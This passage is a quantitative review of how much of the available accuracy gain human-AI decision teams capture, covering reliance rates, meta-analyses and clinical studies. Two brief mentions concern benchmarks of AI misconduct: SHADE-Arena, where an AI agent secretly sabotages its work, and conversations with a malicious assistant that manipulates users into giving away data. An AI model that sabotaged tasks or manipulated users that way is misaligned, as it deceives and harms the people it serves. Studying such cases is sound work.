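# How much of the possible gain human-AI teams capture in practice

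## What can a human and an AI gain by deciding together?

In human-AI decision-making, a person and an AI system both judge the same case before a final decision is made. For example, a radiologist and a computer model each look for damage on a knee scan, or a fact-checker and a chatbot each work out whether a claim is true. The person usually makes the final decision after receiving the AI's input. This was true of more than 95% of the human-AI systems covered in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which gathered results from 106 experiments. In other arrangements, a fixed rule picks one of the two answers. Researchers call the human and the AI a "team" in either case.

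A human and an AI can gain by deciding together only if they make mistakes on different cases. A team that always went with whichever of the two was right would then beat both of them. Measuring how close real teams come to this requires knowing four things about every case: what the human would have decided alone, what the AI would have decided alone, what the team decided, and the correct answer. Seeing the AI's answer can influence the human's, so researchers either record the human's answer first or have a separate group of people work without the AI.

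The measurement also has to come afterwards, because it requires the correct answer. If that answer were already available, there would be no reason to consult the AI. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) stress in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that such measures assess a series of past decisions and do not show a doctor with a patient in the room whether to believe the AI.

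### Four groups of cases

Once the correct answers are in, every case falls into one of four groups: both were right, only the human was right, only the AI was right, or both were wrong. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, use a made-up set of 25 cases to show what follows. Working alone, the AI gets 13 cases wrong and the human gets 15 wrong. On 5 cases both are wrong. These three numbers fix the rest:

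| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 2 | 8 |
| **Human wrong** | 10 | 5 |

The *better single member* is whichever of the two is more accurate over all the cases. Here it is the AI, which got 12 of the 25 cases right (48%), while the human got 10 (40%). A team achieves *complementarity* if it is more accurate than the better single member. Some authors call this "synergy", including Vaccaro and colleagues and, more recently, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*.

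The *best-of-both ceiling* is the accuracy a team would reach if it correctly decided every case that at least one member gets right alone. In the example, that is 20 cases, or 80%. The *available gain* is the difference between this ceiling and the accuracy of the better member alone. The better member gets 12 cases right, so the available gain is 8 cases, or 32 percentage points.

These 8 cases are exactly the ones that only the human gets right. The AI's score already includes the cases that only the AI solves, so the weaker member can add only the cases that it alone gets right. The available gain therefore depends on how much the two sets of right answers overlap, as well as on the two accuracies. Suppose the AI still has 12 right answers and the human 10. The available gain would be zero if all 10 of the human's were among the AI's 12, 10 cases if none were, and about 5 on average if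 right answers fell independently of each other.

Real data show the same thing. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, put 952 test questions to GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, and to paid online participants, whose majority answer counted as the human one. Both were right on 390 questions, only the AI on 266, only the humans on 85, and neither on 211. The AI was therefore the better single member, at 68.9% against 49.9%, and the available gain was the 85 questions, or 8.9 points. (Xu and colleagues speak of the "oracle" and the "headroom" where the terms here are best-of-both ceiling and available gain.)

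The available gain varied a lot with the type of question. On a reading-comprehension test, the humans scored 61%, the AI scored 81%, and the available gain was 9 points. On SHADE-Arena, where the task is to spot an AI agent that is secretly sabotaging its work, the humans scored 42%, the AI scored 58%, and the available gain was 22 points. A large available gain therefore doesn't mean that the human and the AI are accurate on their own. Part of it may also be luck that no team could exploit, since two people guessing at random would also be right on different cases.

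### From errors to a share

Suppose the human and the AI in the 25-case example work together and make 9 errors. That is 4 fewer than the AI's 13, so the team achieves complementarity. But is that a large improvement?

Hemmer and colleagues divide the team's improvement of 4 cases by all 13 of the AI's errors and get 31%. By this measure, a team scores 100% only if it makes no mistakes. Dividing the same improvement by the available gain of 8 cases gives 50%. Of the 8 cases that only the human would have solved, the team got 3 right, or 38%. This last figure is the *gross capture*, the share of the weaker member's useful corrections that the team adopts.

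So the same team decisions yield 31%, 50% or 38%, depending on the measure. The improvement of 4 is a net figure. The team adopted 3 of the human's 8 corrections and solved 3 of the 5 cases that neither member could solve alone, but it got wrong 2 cases that the AI would have got right without help. Gross capture counts only the 3 adopted corrections.

Hemmer and colleagues use a related division. They call the 8 cases *inherent* potential, because one member already has the right answer, and the 5 cases *collaborative* potential, because only some exchange between the members could produce it. By their count, the team realizes 3 of the 8 inherent cases and, after subtracting the 2 spoiled cases, 1 of the 5 collaborative ones. They also apply this division in two experiments of their own.

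From here on, *realized share* means the figure of 50%, that is:

realized share = (team accuracy − accuracy of the better single member) ÷ (best-of-both ceiling − accuracy of the better single member)

In the example, this is (64% − 48%) ÷ (80% − 48%). For numerical answers such as prices, the formula uses the reduction in average error instead of the rise in accuracy. The ceiling is then the average error that would remain if the team always used the closer of the two estimates.

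The best-of-both ceiling is a fairer standard than perfection because it counts only cases in which at least one member had the right answer. When some cases are beyond both members, measuring against perfection makes any team on a hard task look wasteful. The best-of-both ceiling is still hard to reach, since the team would always have to know which member to believe.

The more serious objection is to gross capture, which can be high even when the team does worse than the AI alone. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) assembled data from seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis, and then made a final decision. In one study, radiologists read knee MRI scans with a simulated AI. Alone, the radiologists were right in 76% of readings and the AI in 80%. In 223 readings only the radiologist was right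 at first, and in 202 of these the radiologist kept the correct answer, a gross capture of 91%. But in 238 of the 284 readings in which only the AI was right, the radiologist kept the wrong answer. The final accuracy was 77%. The AI alone would have produced 46 more correct readings than the team did, so the realized share is −46 out of 223, or about −21%.

A negative share means that the team lost more of the better member's right answers than it gained in new ones. The radiologists in this study kept nearly all of their right answers because they rarely changed any answer, right or wrong.

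In another of the seven studies endoscopists judged video clips of growths in the bowel, this time with a real AI tool. Here the humans were the better single member, with 77% against the AI's 73%, and the team reached 80%. Where only the AI was right, the endoscopists took over its answer in 827 of 1,078 cases. They also solved 245 cases that both had got wrong. Against this stand 713 cases in which an endoscopist gave up an answer that had been correct. The net gain is 359 cases, a third of what was available. The counts that Campagner and colleagues give for the two studies can be set beside the made-up example:

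| | 25-case example | Knee MRI | Bowel endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2 | 958 | 6,637 |
| Only the human right | 8 | 223 | 1,494 |
| Only the AI right | 10 | 284 | 1,078 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 83 | 1,371 |
| Better single member | AI, 48% | AI, 80% | human, 77% |
| Best-of-both ceiling | 80% | 95% | 87% |
| Team | 64% | 77% | 80% |
| Gross capture | 38% | 91% | 77% |
| Realized share | 50% | −21% | 33% |

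The realized share can in principle exceed 100%, if a team solves enough of the cases that both members got wrong alone. It is also unstable when the available gain is small. The questions that Xu and colleagues used included 88 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, and the humans were right and the AI wrong on only 5 of these. One more or one fewer correct team answer would therefore change the share by 20 percentage points.

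### Where the differences come from

Hemmer and colleagues trace the differences between human and AI to two sources, information and ability. A radiologist may have talked to the patient or read the medical record, while the model has only the image; a driving assistant may use laser sensors whose readings the driver never sees. Their abilities also differ, so they process even identical information differently. A model can pick up tiny variations and patterns across huge numbers of examples, whereas people learn from a few examples and draw on a general understanding of how the physical and social world works. A taxonomy by Rastogi and colleagues, which *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) summarizes, adds that the two may pursue different objectives or be able to give different kinds of output.

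Xu and colleagues read through the questions on which humans and AI disagreed and found some patterns in who was right. On a test of factual questions, all 12 items that only the humans got right needed a single, easily searched fact, such as an actress's earliest film as a producer. The items that only the AI got right required chaining several facts together. In a set of conversations with a possibly malicious AI assistant, the humans caught attempts at social manipulation, such as steering a researcher towards giving away an email address, and the AI caught technical threats such as disguised links. These patterns are suggestive at best, because the groups are small, and on most of the other tests the humans alone were right on only 5 to 14 questions. Still, such patterns matter, because a team can learn whom to trust on which type of case only if errors depend on the type.

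Differences between the human and the AI can also help with cases that neither solves alone. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that reports no cancer, when the tumour is in fact benign. If the radiologist sees which region of the scan drove the AI's output and combines this with the patient's history, the radiologist may reach the correct diagnosis, which neither had proposed. Averaging can have the same effect with numerical estimates. If one estimate is too high and the other too low by a similar amount, their average is closer to the true value than either.

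A human and an AI can sometimes reach the right answer together on a question that each got wrong alone, as the 245 rescued endoscopy cases show. Xu and colleagues describe such questions as a floor on errors for any combination of human and AI, but that floor applies to a rule that only picks one of the two given answers, which is the main kind of team they tested.

### Helping the human and beating both

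Reports that an AI "improves" human decisions often compare the team only with the unaided human. Vaccaro and colleagues call beating the unaided human *human augmentation* and distinguish it from *synergy*, which requires the team to beat the AI as well. The radiologists reading knee scans achieved augmentation, improving from 76% to 77%, but their realized share is negative.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023) shows that a human-AI team can do better than people alone without doing better than the AI alone. Participants had to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones or name the species of birds in photographs. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that 73% were right in each task, but told participants that the AI was 90% accurate. When participants also saw notes about the AI's weak spots, the team scored 69% on the reviews,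 which was better than the 55% people scored alone but worse than accepting every answer from the AI. On the birds, the team scored 90%, compared with 81% for people alone and 73% for the AI.

These figures don't show how far the errors overlapped, so they give only a bound on the realized share. The ceiling can't be above 100%, so the available gain on the birds was at most 19 points. The team gained 9 points, a realized share of at least 47%. This bound is rough because each condition had only about 25 people.

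The right standard depends on whether the AI could do the job alone. Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation is a sensible goal where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation, or where the AI does not align with human values. For example, a hospital that must have a doctor sign every diagnosis benefits whenever the AI helps its doctors diagnose more accurately. Where no such constraint exists, Steyvers and Kumar ask in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024) why people should be involved at all if they could do better by always following the AI.

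Even the stricter standard is relative, however. Ferrario and colleagues observe that a poor human and a poor AI can achieve complementarity by performing somewhat less badly together. The team in the 25-case example achieves it while getting more than a third of its cases wrong.

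## How do reliance rates translate into realized gain?

When a person and an AI disagree and one of them is right, the person can make the mistake of keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice or abandoning a right answer to follow wrong advice. Many researchers report how often people avoid each mistake but don't compute a realized share. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used pair of rates to measure this in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten use one of the two rates and nine use the other.

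In this procedure, a person judges a case alone, sees the AI's advice, and then keeps or changes their answer. Psychologists had long used this sequence to study how people take advice from one another. Schemmer and colleagues adopted it because simpler measures, such as how often people end up agreeing with correct advice, cannot distinguish people the AI persuaded from people who already agreed with it. For the same reason, they exclude all cases where the first answer matches the advice.

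They then compute *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) from the cases that only the AI got right at first, and *relative self-reliance* (RSR) from the cases that only the person got right:

RAIR = (person first wrong, AI right, person finally right) ÷ (person first wrong, AI right)

RSR = (person first right, AI wrong, person finally right) ÷ (person first right, AI wrong)

Someone who always adopts the AI's answer has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and these rates are reversed for someone who never changes their answer. A person choosing between the two answers would need 100% on both measures to obtain the whole available gain. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will manage this in practice, because some AI errors are random and give no sign that a person could recognize.

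Gross capture equals RSR if the AI is the better single member and RAIR if the human is. The radiologists reading knee scans had an RSR of 91% but a RAIR of only 16%.

### An experiment with hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues measured the two rates in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. After two practice reviews with feedback, each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants received a fixed payment plus 12 cents for each right answer. The AI was a conventional text classifier that was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on half of them. They did not tell participants how accurate it was. One group of 100 saw only the AI's verdict. The other 99 participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had counted for or against the verdict.

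| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 30% | 39% |
| RSR | 72% | 69% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The explanations raised RAIR by nine points, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. The small drop in RSR could easily be due to chance. Between first and final answers, accuracy fell by 1.6 points in the group without explanations and rose by 2.5 points in the group with them. People alone were more accurate than the AI, which scored 50% on the selected reviews. Neither group's final answers were reliably better than its first ones, so neither achieved complementarity.

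Without explanations, people switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the disagreements where it was right and 28% of those where it was wrong. These similar rates suggest that people could hardly tell right advice from wrong, and that their RSR of 72% was high because they seldom switched at all. Schemmer and colleagues instead took that RSR as a sign that people were good at recognizing wrong advice. With explanations, people switched in 39% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 31% of those where it was wrong. The difference between the two switching rates, which equals RAIR + RSR − 100%, is a simple measure of how well people tell good advice from bad. It was about 1 point without explanations and 8 points with them.

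Participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, as one would expect if trust makes people more willing to switch to the AI's answer but no better at choosing when to. The explanations did not change how much people trusted the AI. Schemmer and colleagues suspected that the highlighted words had instead taught people something about fake reviews. *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with 100 participants, found a relationship between learning and appropriate reliance.

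Later results on explanations have been less encouraging. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared plain advice with advice that included highlighted features, similar example cases, or both, in a two-part experiment with 274 people. None of the explanations improved either rate. Those that included examples made people more likely to follow wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand.

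Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. This raised accuracy on average because the AI was right 75% of the time. Mishra and colleagues see the same pattern in earlier research, where explanations make people follow advice more without helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The nine points of RAIR in the hotel-review experiment are therefore weak evidence for explanations in general.

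### From two rates to one share

A higher RAIR or RSR is always an improvement if the other rate stays the same. Usually the other rate changes too, so each has to be weighted by the number of cases it covers.

Let A be the number of cases that only the AI gets right and B the number that only the human gets right. Suppose that the AI is the better single member, so that A is larger than B, and that the team always picks one of the two answers. The team then gets every case right that both members got right, plus RAIR × A of the AI's cases and RSR × B of the human's. The AI alone gets the shared cases right and all A of its own. Compared with the AI, the team therefore gains RSR × B cases and loses (1 − RAIR) × A. The available gain is B, and dividing by it gives:

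realized share = RSR − (1 − RAIR) × A/B

Take 200 cases, of which both members get 120 right and both get 20 wrong. Only the AI is right on 40 and only the human on 20. The AI alone scores 160 (80%), the human 140 (70%), and the best-of-both ceiling is 180 (90%). Three teams with different rates would do as follows:

| RAIR | RSR | Right where only the AI was | Right where only the human was | Team total | Realized share |
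|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 24 of 40 | 18 of 20 | 162 | 10% |
| 40% | 90% | 16 of 40 | 18 of 20 | 154 | −30% |
| 90% | 60% | 36 of 40 | 12 of 20 | 168 | 40% |

The team with an RSR of 60% beats both teams with an RSR of 90%. Because A is twice B, each point of RAIR adds two points of realized share, and each point of RSR adds one. Even a person who never gave up a right answer would need a RAIR above 50% to beat the AI.

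If the human is the better member, the roles are reversed. The available gain is now A, and the formula becomes:

realized share = RAIR − (1 − RSR) × B/A

Suppose that in the same example only the human is right on 40 cases and only the AI on 20. The team with a RAIR of 60% and an RSR of 90% now has a realized share of 40%, and the team with 90% and 60% has 10%. The team with 40% and 90%, which did much worse than the better member before, now has 20%. Ranking teams or interfaces by these two rates therefore requires knowing which member is better and by how much. Roughly, accepting the AI's correct answers matters more when the AI is the better member, and keeping one's own correct answers matters more when the human is.

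The hotel reviews show how strongly the result depends on this balance. If participants were equally accurate on the reviews the AI got right and those it got wrong, the available gain was about 22 or 23 points, and the final accuracies correspond to realized shares of roughly −7% without explanations and 11% with them. But the AI's accuracy was 50% only because of how the reviews were selected. On an ordinary sample it would be right 86% of the time and would be by far the better member. If people kept the same RAIR and RSR there, the group with explanations would reach about 67% accuracy, and its realized share would be around −250%. People might follow a visibly better AI more readily, so this is not a forecast, but it does show that rates measured on a selected set of cases can't simply be applied to the AI's normal work.

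The formulas also show how a team can improve without anyone becoming a better judge of advice. Suppose a team in the 200-case example has a RAIR of 60% and an RSR of 80%, which gives it 160 right answers, as many as the AI. One new interface makes people follow the AI more often whether or not it is right, so RAIR rises to 80% and RSR falls to 60%. Another helps people spot the AI's errors, so RAIR stays at 60% and RSR rises to 100%. Either way the team gets 164 right answers, a realized share of 20%. The number of cases in which people switch to the AI's answer rises from 28 to 40 with the first interface and falls to 24 with the second.

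Schoeffer et al. make this point in general terms in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*. Two interventions can raise accuracy by the same amount even if one makes people follow the AI more and the other makes them follow it less. Following a better AI more often raises expected accuracy even if people cannot tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. But if someone switches to the AI's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong, their rates of accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice add up to 100%. Their realized share is then at best zero, which they reach by always following the better member. A share above zero requires some ability to tell when the AI is right, or answers that neither member gave at first. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish between the loss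 from following the AI too much or too little overall and the loss from failing to tell when to follow it.

People sometimes abandon an answer that the AI has just confirmed, so the team's final answer is not always the human's first answer or the AI's. Let R be the number of cases that both members got wrong at first and the team finally got right, and S the number that both got right and the team finally got wrong. The realized share then changes by (R − S)/B if the AI is the better member and by (R − S)/A if the human is. For the endoscopists who judged growths in the bowel, RAIR and RSR alone would give a realized share of 27%, but including R = 245 and S = 173 raises it to 33%.

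### When does appropriate reliance produce complementarity?

Researchers often treat "appropriate reliance" as the route to complementarity, or even as the same thing. Schemmer and colleagues equate the two by defining reliance as appropriate whenever the team beats both members. Their condition for this, in the notation used here, is RSR × B > (1 − RAIR) × A, which means that the human's useful corrections must outnumber the right AI answers the human rejects.

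This condition only shows whether the team beats the AI. In their experiment, the final answers of participants who saw no explanations were 53.9% correct, which was better than the AI's 50% but worse than the participants' own first answers. When the human is more accurate than the AI, a second condition is needed to show whether the team beats the human.

Campagner and colleagues call the condition just given *Human Correction*. It means that when the final decision sides with the human against the AI, the AI is more often wrong than right. They pair it with *Algorithmic Correction*, RAIR × A > (1 − RSR) × B, which means that when the final decision sides with the AI against the human, the human is more often wrong than right. If the team never departs from an answer that both members gave, it achieves complementarity exactly when both conditions hold. If it does depart from such answers,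 the left side of each condition must exceed the right by more than S − R, where S is the number of shared right answers the team changes to wrong ones and R is the number of shared errors it corrects. Subtracting S − R from each surplus gives the numerators of the two share formulas, with the correction included.

Campagner and colleagues use a separate definition of appropriate reliance, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words. People must accept the AI's answer more than half the time when only the AI is right (RAIR above 50%), and keep their own more than half the time when only they are right (RSR above 50%).

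By this definition, appropriate reliance and complementarity can each occur without the other. In the 200-case example, a team with 60% on both rates relies appropriately but gets only 156 cases right, 4 fewer than the AI alone. A team with a RAIR of 90% and an RSR of 40% does not rely appropriately, yet it gets 164 right, 4 more than the AI alone. In one of the seven medical studies, clinicians who rated the activity of ulcerative colitis also achieved complementarity without appropriate reliance, with a RAIR of 34%.

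Campagner and colleagues prove that appropriate reliance leads to complementarity under certain further conditions, provided that the team corrects at least as many answers that both members got wrong as it spoils answers that both got right. It is enough, for instance, if people wrongly give in to the AI exactly as often as they wrongly overrule it. If the AI is the better member, it is also enough if they wrongly give in more often than they wrongly overrule it. This is because an RSR above 50% means that people rightly overrule the AI more often than they wrongly give in to it. If they also wrongly give in more often than they wrongly overrule it, overruling does more good than harm, and the team beats the AI. If the human is the better member, it is also enough if people wrongly overrule the AI more often than they wrongly give in.

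Two of the theorem's eight conditions are too weak to guarantee complementarity. One requires that people wrongly overrule the AI more often than they wrongly give in to it, and that they rightly adopt its answers more often than they rightly reject them. The team with 60% on both rates meets this condition (16 cases against 8, and 24 against 12) but still does worse than the AI. The other condition reverses both comparisons and fails in the same way when the human is the better member. For these two conditions, the implication holds only in the opposite direction, so a team that achieves complementarity and never departs from a shared answer must also be relying appropriately.

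This gap doesn't affect the main conclusion. Whether a team gains anything depends on the numbers of cases, which can be badly balanced even when both rates are above 50%. It would help if researchers reported A and B alongside RAIR and RSR, because anyone could then compute the realized share.

### Limits of the two rates

Each person contributes few cases to either rate. In the hotel-review experiment, a participant of average accuracy would have been wrong on three or four of the eight reviews that the AI got right, and right on four or five of the others. One changed answer moves such a person's RAIR by more than 25 points, and a person with no cases of the relevant kind has no rate. Averaging over many people reduces the noise, but the average can differ from the pooled rate. If one participant adopts the AI's right answer in 2 cases out of 2 and another in 2 out of 8, their average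 RAIR is 63%, but their pooled rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The formulas for the realized share need the pooled rate.

RAIR also counts corrections that people would have made without the AI's advice. Someone who answers the same question twice may notice a mistake the second time, and if the AI happened to be right, the new answer counts as reliance on it. RSR has the corresponding problem, since people sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one on their own. This makes no difference to the realized share, because only the final answer matters. But measuring what the advice itself contributed would require a comparison group that answers twice without seeing any advice.

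Giving a first answer may change how people use the advice. Schemmer and colleagues point out that someone who has already committed to an answer is mentally prepared and may be less easily misled, but may also be anchored to that answer and take the AI less seriously. They suspect that this anchoring contributed to the low RAIR in their experiment. In many workplaces, people see the AI's output from the start, so rates from a three-step experiment may overstate RSR and understate RAIR there. Given the formulas above, this bias would make a team with a superior AI look worse than it is. Schemmer and colleagues suggest the alternative of predicting each person's first answer with a model trained on people who worked without the AI, though this too is only an approximation. Most studies still ask for a first answer, including 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The participants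 in 20 of the 22 were laypeople, who may treat advice differently from experienced professionals.

Neither rate measures confidence. If the AI's advice lowers a doctor's confidence in a wrong diagnosis from 95% to 55%, the doctor may order another test, but the case still counts as a failure under RAIR. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the advice, and analysed it separately from the two rates. Campagner and colleagues regard confidence as central to Human Correction, because people can overrule the AI selectively only if they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. They recommend measuring both the reliance patterns and how well confidence tracks correctness.

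Finally, both rates require one first answer, one piece of advice and one final answer, each clearly right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that conversations with language models rarely have this form. A user may accept a chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation, or let an early reply shape every later question, and may never form an answer independent of the chatbot's. An experimenter can still compute RAIR and RSR by imposing the three steps on the conversation, but the result then describes a way of using the chatbot that few people would choose.

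## How much of the available gain do teams capture in experiments?

Few experimenters report enough to compute a realized share, but many report whether the team beat the better of the human and the AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected these results from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, and found 106 in 74 papers. Many of these tested several interfaces or scored performance in several ways, which gave 370 comparisons in total.

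The tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices and writing code, and the results came in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores among participants, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

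On average, the teams did worse than the better single member, with a g of −0.23. They did better than the humans alone, with a g of 0.64. So the AI usually helped people, but the experimenters would have got better results still by leaving each task to whichever member was better at it. The average conceals large differences:

| Comparisons | g against the better single member | 95% confidence interval |
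|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Human better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

About 85% of the comparisons involved decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, people produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 comparisons involved creation tasks, so the average gain in those tasks could be due to chance, but the difference in average gain between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be.

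Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more than whether the AI explained its answers or displayed its confidence. Researchers had studied explanations and confidence displays heavily, but neither made a detectable difference on average. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people were better than the AI at judging birds, and the team beat both. The team did not beat both at judging hotel reviews.

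These figures measure gain or loss, not the share of the available gain that teams captured. The realized share has the same sign, but its size also depends on how much gain was available. Suppose a team scores 3 points below the AI in an experiment where participants' scores have a standard deviation of 13 points. Its g is −0.23, the same as the overall average. The realized share is −60% if the available gain was 5 points, but only −14% if it was 22 points. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded averages and standard deviations, which do not show how often the human and the AI were right on different cases, so nobody can convert their results into shares.

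The overall average also describes few individual teams well. Real differences between experiments, rather than chance, account for about 98% of the variation in the results, and the features that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only part of it. The standard is slightly harsh too, because researchers identify the better member after seeing the scores. When the human and the AI score close together, a lucky result for either one raises the score the team has to beat.

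### Newer and reanalysed results

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human supervision of AI, notes that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. More recent evidence gives little support for reading this as a sign that the losses were disappearing as AI improved.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier meta-analysis for generative AI. This time AI agents searched for the papers, decided which ones qualified and extracted the numbers. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier meta-analysis. Teams again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) and worse than their better member alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the loss to −0.20.

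There is much less evidence for the loss than for the benefit to humans. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone, and these experiments may differ from the rest. For instance, researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone when they suspect it can do the whole job. The automated method can also make mistakes. An AI model from another developer checked 30 papers at each stage and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different developers may make similar errors.

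In the newer data, team performance was higher relative to that of the better member working alone when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. The earlier meta-analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain could easily be due to chance. Neither result shows that dividing the work causes the improvement, because tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways.

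The way researchers run these experiments may also depress the averages. Berger and colleagues reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that a typical participant worked through about 30 cases in a single session, had no practice, and was never told the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the right answers in any condition. In those conditions, teams did slightly better than the better of the human and the AI alone (g = 0.12). In the other conditions they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

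The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers. In those cases, g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. This is plausible, but only 24 comparisons included both explanations and feedback. No experiment varied the feedback itself, so some other difference between the experiments could be responsible.

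### House prices and distorted photographs

In two online experiments, Hemmer and colleagues measured both the available gain and how much of it teams captured. In each, participants first answered alone. The researchers then showed them the AI's answer and asked them to give a final answer by adjusting it where they thought necessary.

The first experiment was about information that only the human has. Participants estimated the prices of 15 detached houses, with the listing price as the correct answer. The AI, trained on thousands of other houses, gave an estimate and a range based on each house's street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. One group of participants saw the same facts as the AI, and the other also saw a photograph of the house, which the AI did not have. Hemmer and colleagues analysed data from 101 of the 120 participants, after excluding outliers and people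 who had entered impossible prices.

The second experiment was about differences in ability. Participants named the object in each of 15 photographs, which visual noise made hard to recognize, choosing from 16 categories such as aeroplane, dog and car. One group worked with an ordinary image classifier and the other with a "complementary" classifier, which was also trained on people's answers to make it more likely to get right what people get wrong. The researchers chose the photographs so that each classifier got four wrong and the two made different mistakes. They analysed data from 144 participants.

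The realized shares in the last row are each team's average improvement over the AI divided by the average available gain. They are calculated here from the published averages, while the gross captures are Hemmer and colleagues' own figures.

| | Houses, facts only | Houses, with photograph | Images, ordinary AI | Images, complementary AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 48 | 76 | 68 |
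| Error of human alone | $251,282 | $200,510 | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| Error of AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Error of team | $160,095 | $148,009 | 24.7% | 14.6% |
| Error at the best-of-both ceiling | $120,085 | $101,110 | 20.3% | 1.9% |
| Available gain | $42,995 | $61,970 | 6.4 points | 24.8 points |
| Gross capture | 34% | 45% | 58% | 89% |
| Realized share | 7% | 24% | 30% | 49% |

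All four teams did better than the AI, but for the houses without photographs the difference could easily be due to chance, so the 7% is hard to tell apart from zero.

In every column, the realized share is much lower than the gross capture, because people also made good AI answers worse. For the houses with photographs, the final estimates captured $27,860 of the $61,970 available where the participant's own estimate was closer than the AI's. Other changes made the estimates worse by $12,789, mostly where the AI's estimate had been closer, leaving a net gain of $15,071. Without photographs, people captured $14,468 and lost $11,483. Some gains have already been subtracted from these losses, because on three of the 15 houses the average final estimate was more accurate than both the average person's first estimate and the AI's.

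The same thing happened with the images. People working with the complementary AI kept 22.0 of the 24.8 points they could add (89%) but lost 9.9 points elsewhere, so the team obtained only about half of the available gain. In about 28% of their answers, the AI was right and the person was wrong. If people seldom abandoned an answer the AI had confirmed, they must have rejected roughly a third of the AI's useful corrections.

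The team's result improved for different reasons in the two experiments. The complementary AI raised the net gain from 1.9 to 12.1 points, about sixfold. Most of this came from the available gain, which almost quadrupled, while the realized share rose by a factor of 1.6. Photographs raised the net gain about fivefold, but the available gain grew by less than half, so most of the improvement came from the realized share. The second comparison is shaky because the starting share may be zero, but the result makes sense. A photograph can show that a house is run-down, which gives people a reason to overrule the AI on that particular house.

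The complementary AI's mistakes were also unusually easy to catch. People working alone were right 93% of the time on the four images it got wrong, compared with 24% on those the ordinary AI got wrong. Someone who can see a dog is unlikely to accept the label "car". The experiment fairly demonstrates what happens when teammates fail on different cases, but the researchers had selected the images to produce that difference. On the full set of test images, the complementary AI was wrong 34% of the time and the ordinary one 27%, so making an AI more useful to a partner can make it worse on its own.

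### Seven clinical data sets

The results are less favourable in the seven medical data sets that Campagner and colleagues assembled. Two of these are the knee-scan and bowel-growth data sets described earlier. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) first reported the bowel-growth data in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*.

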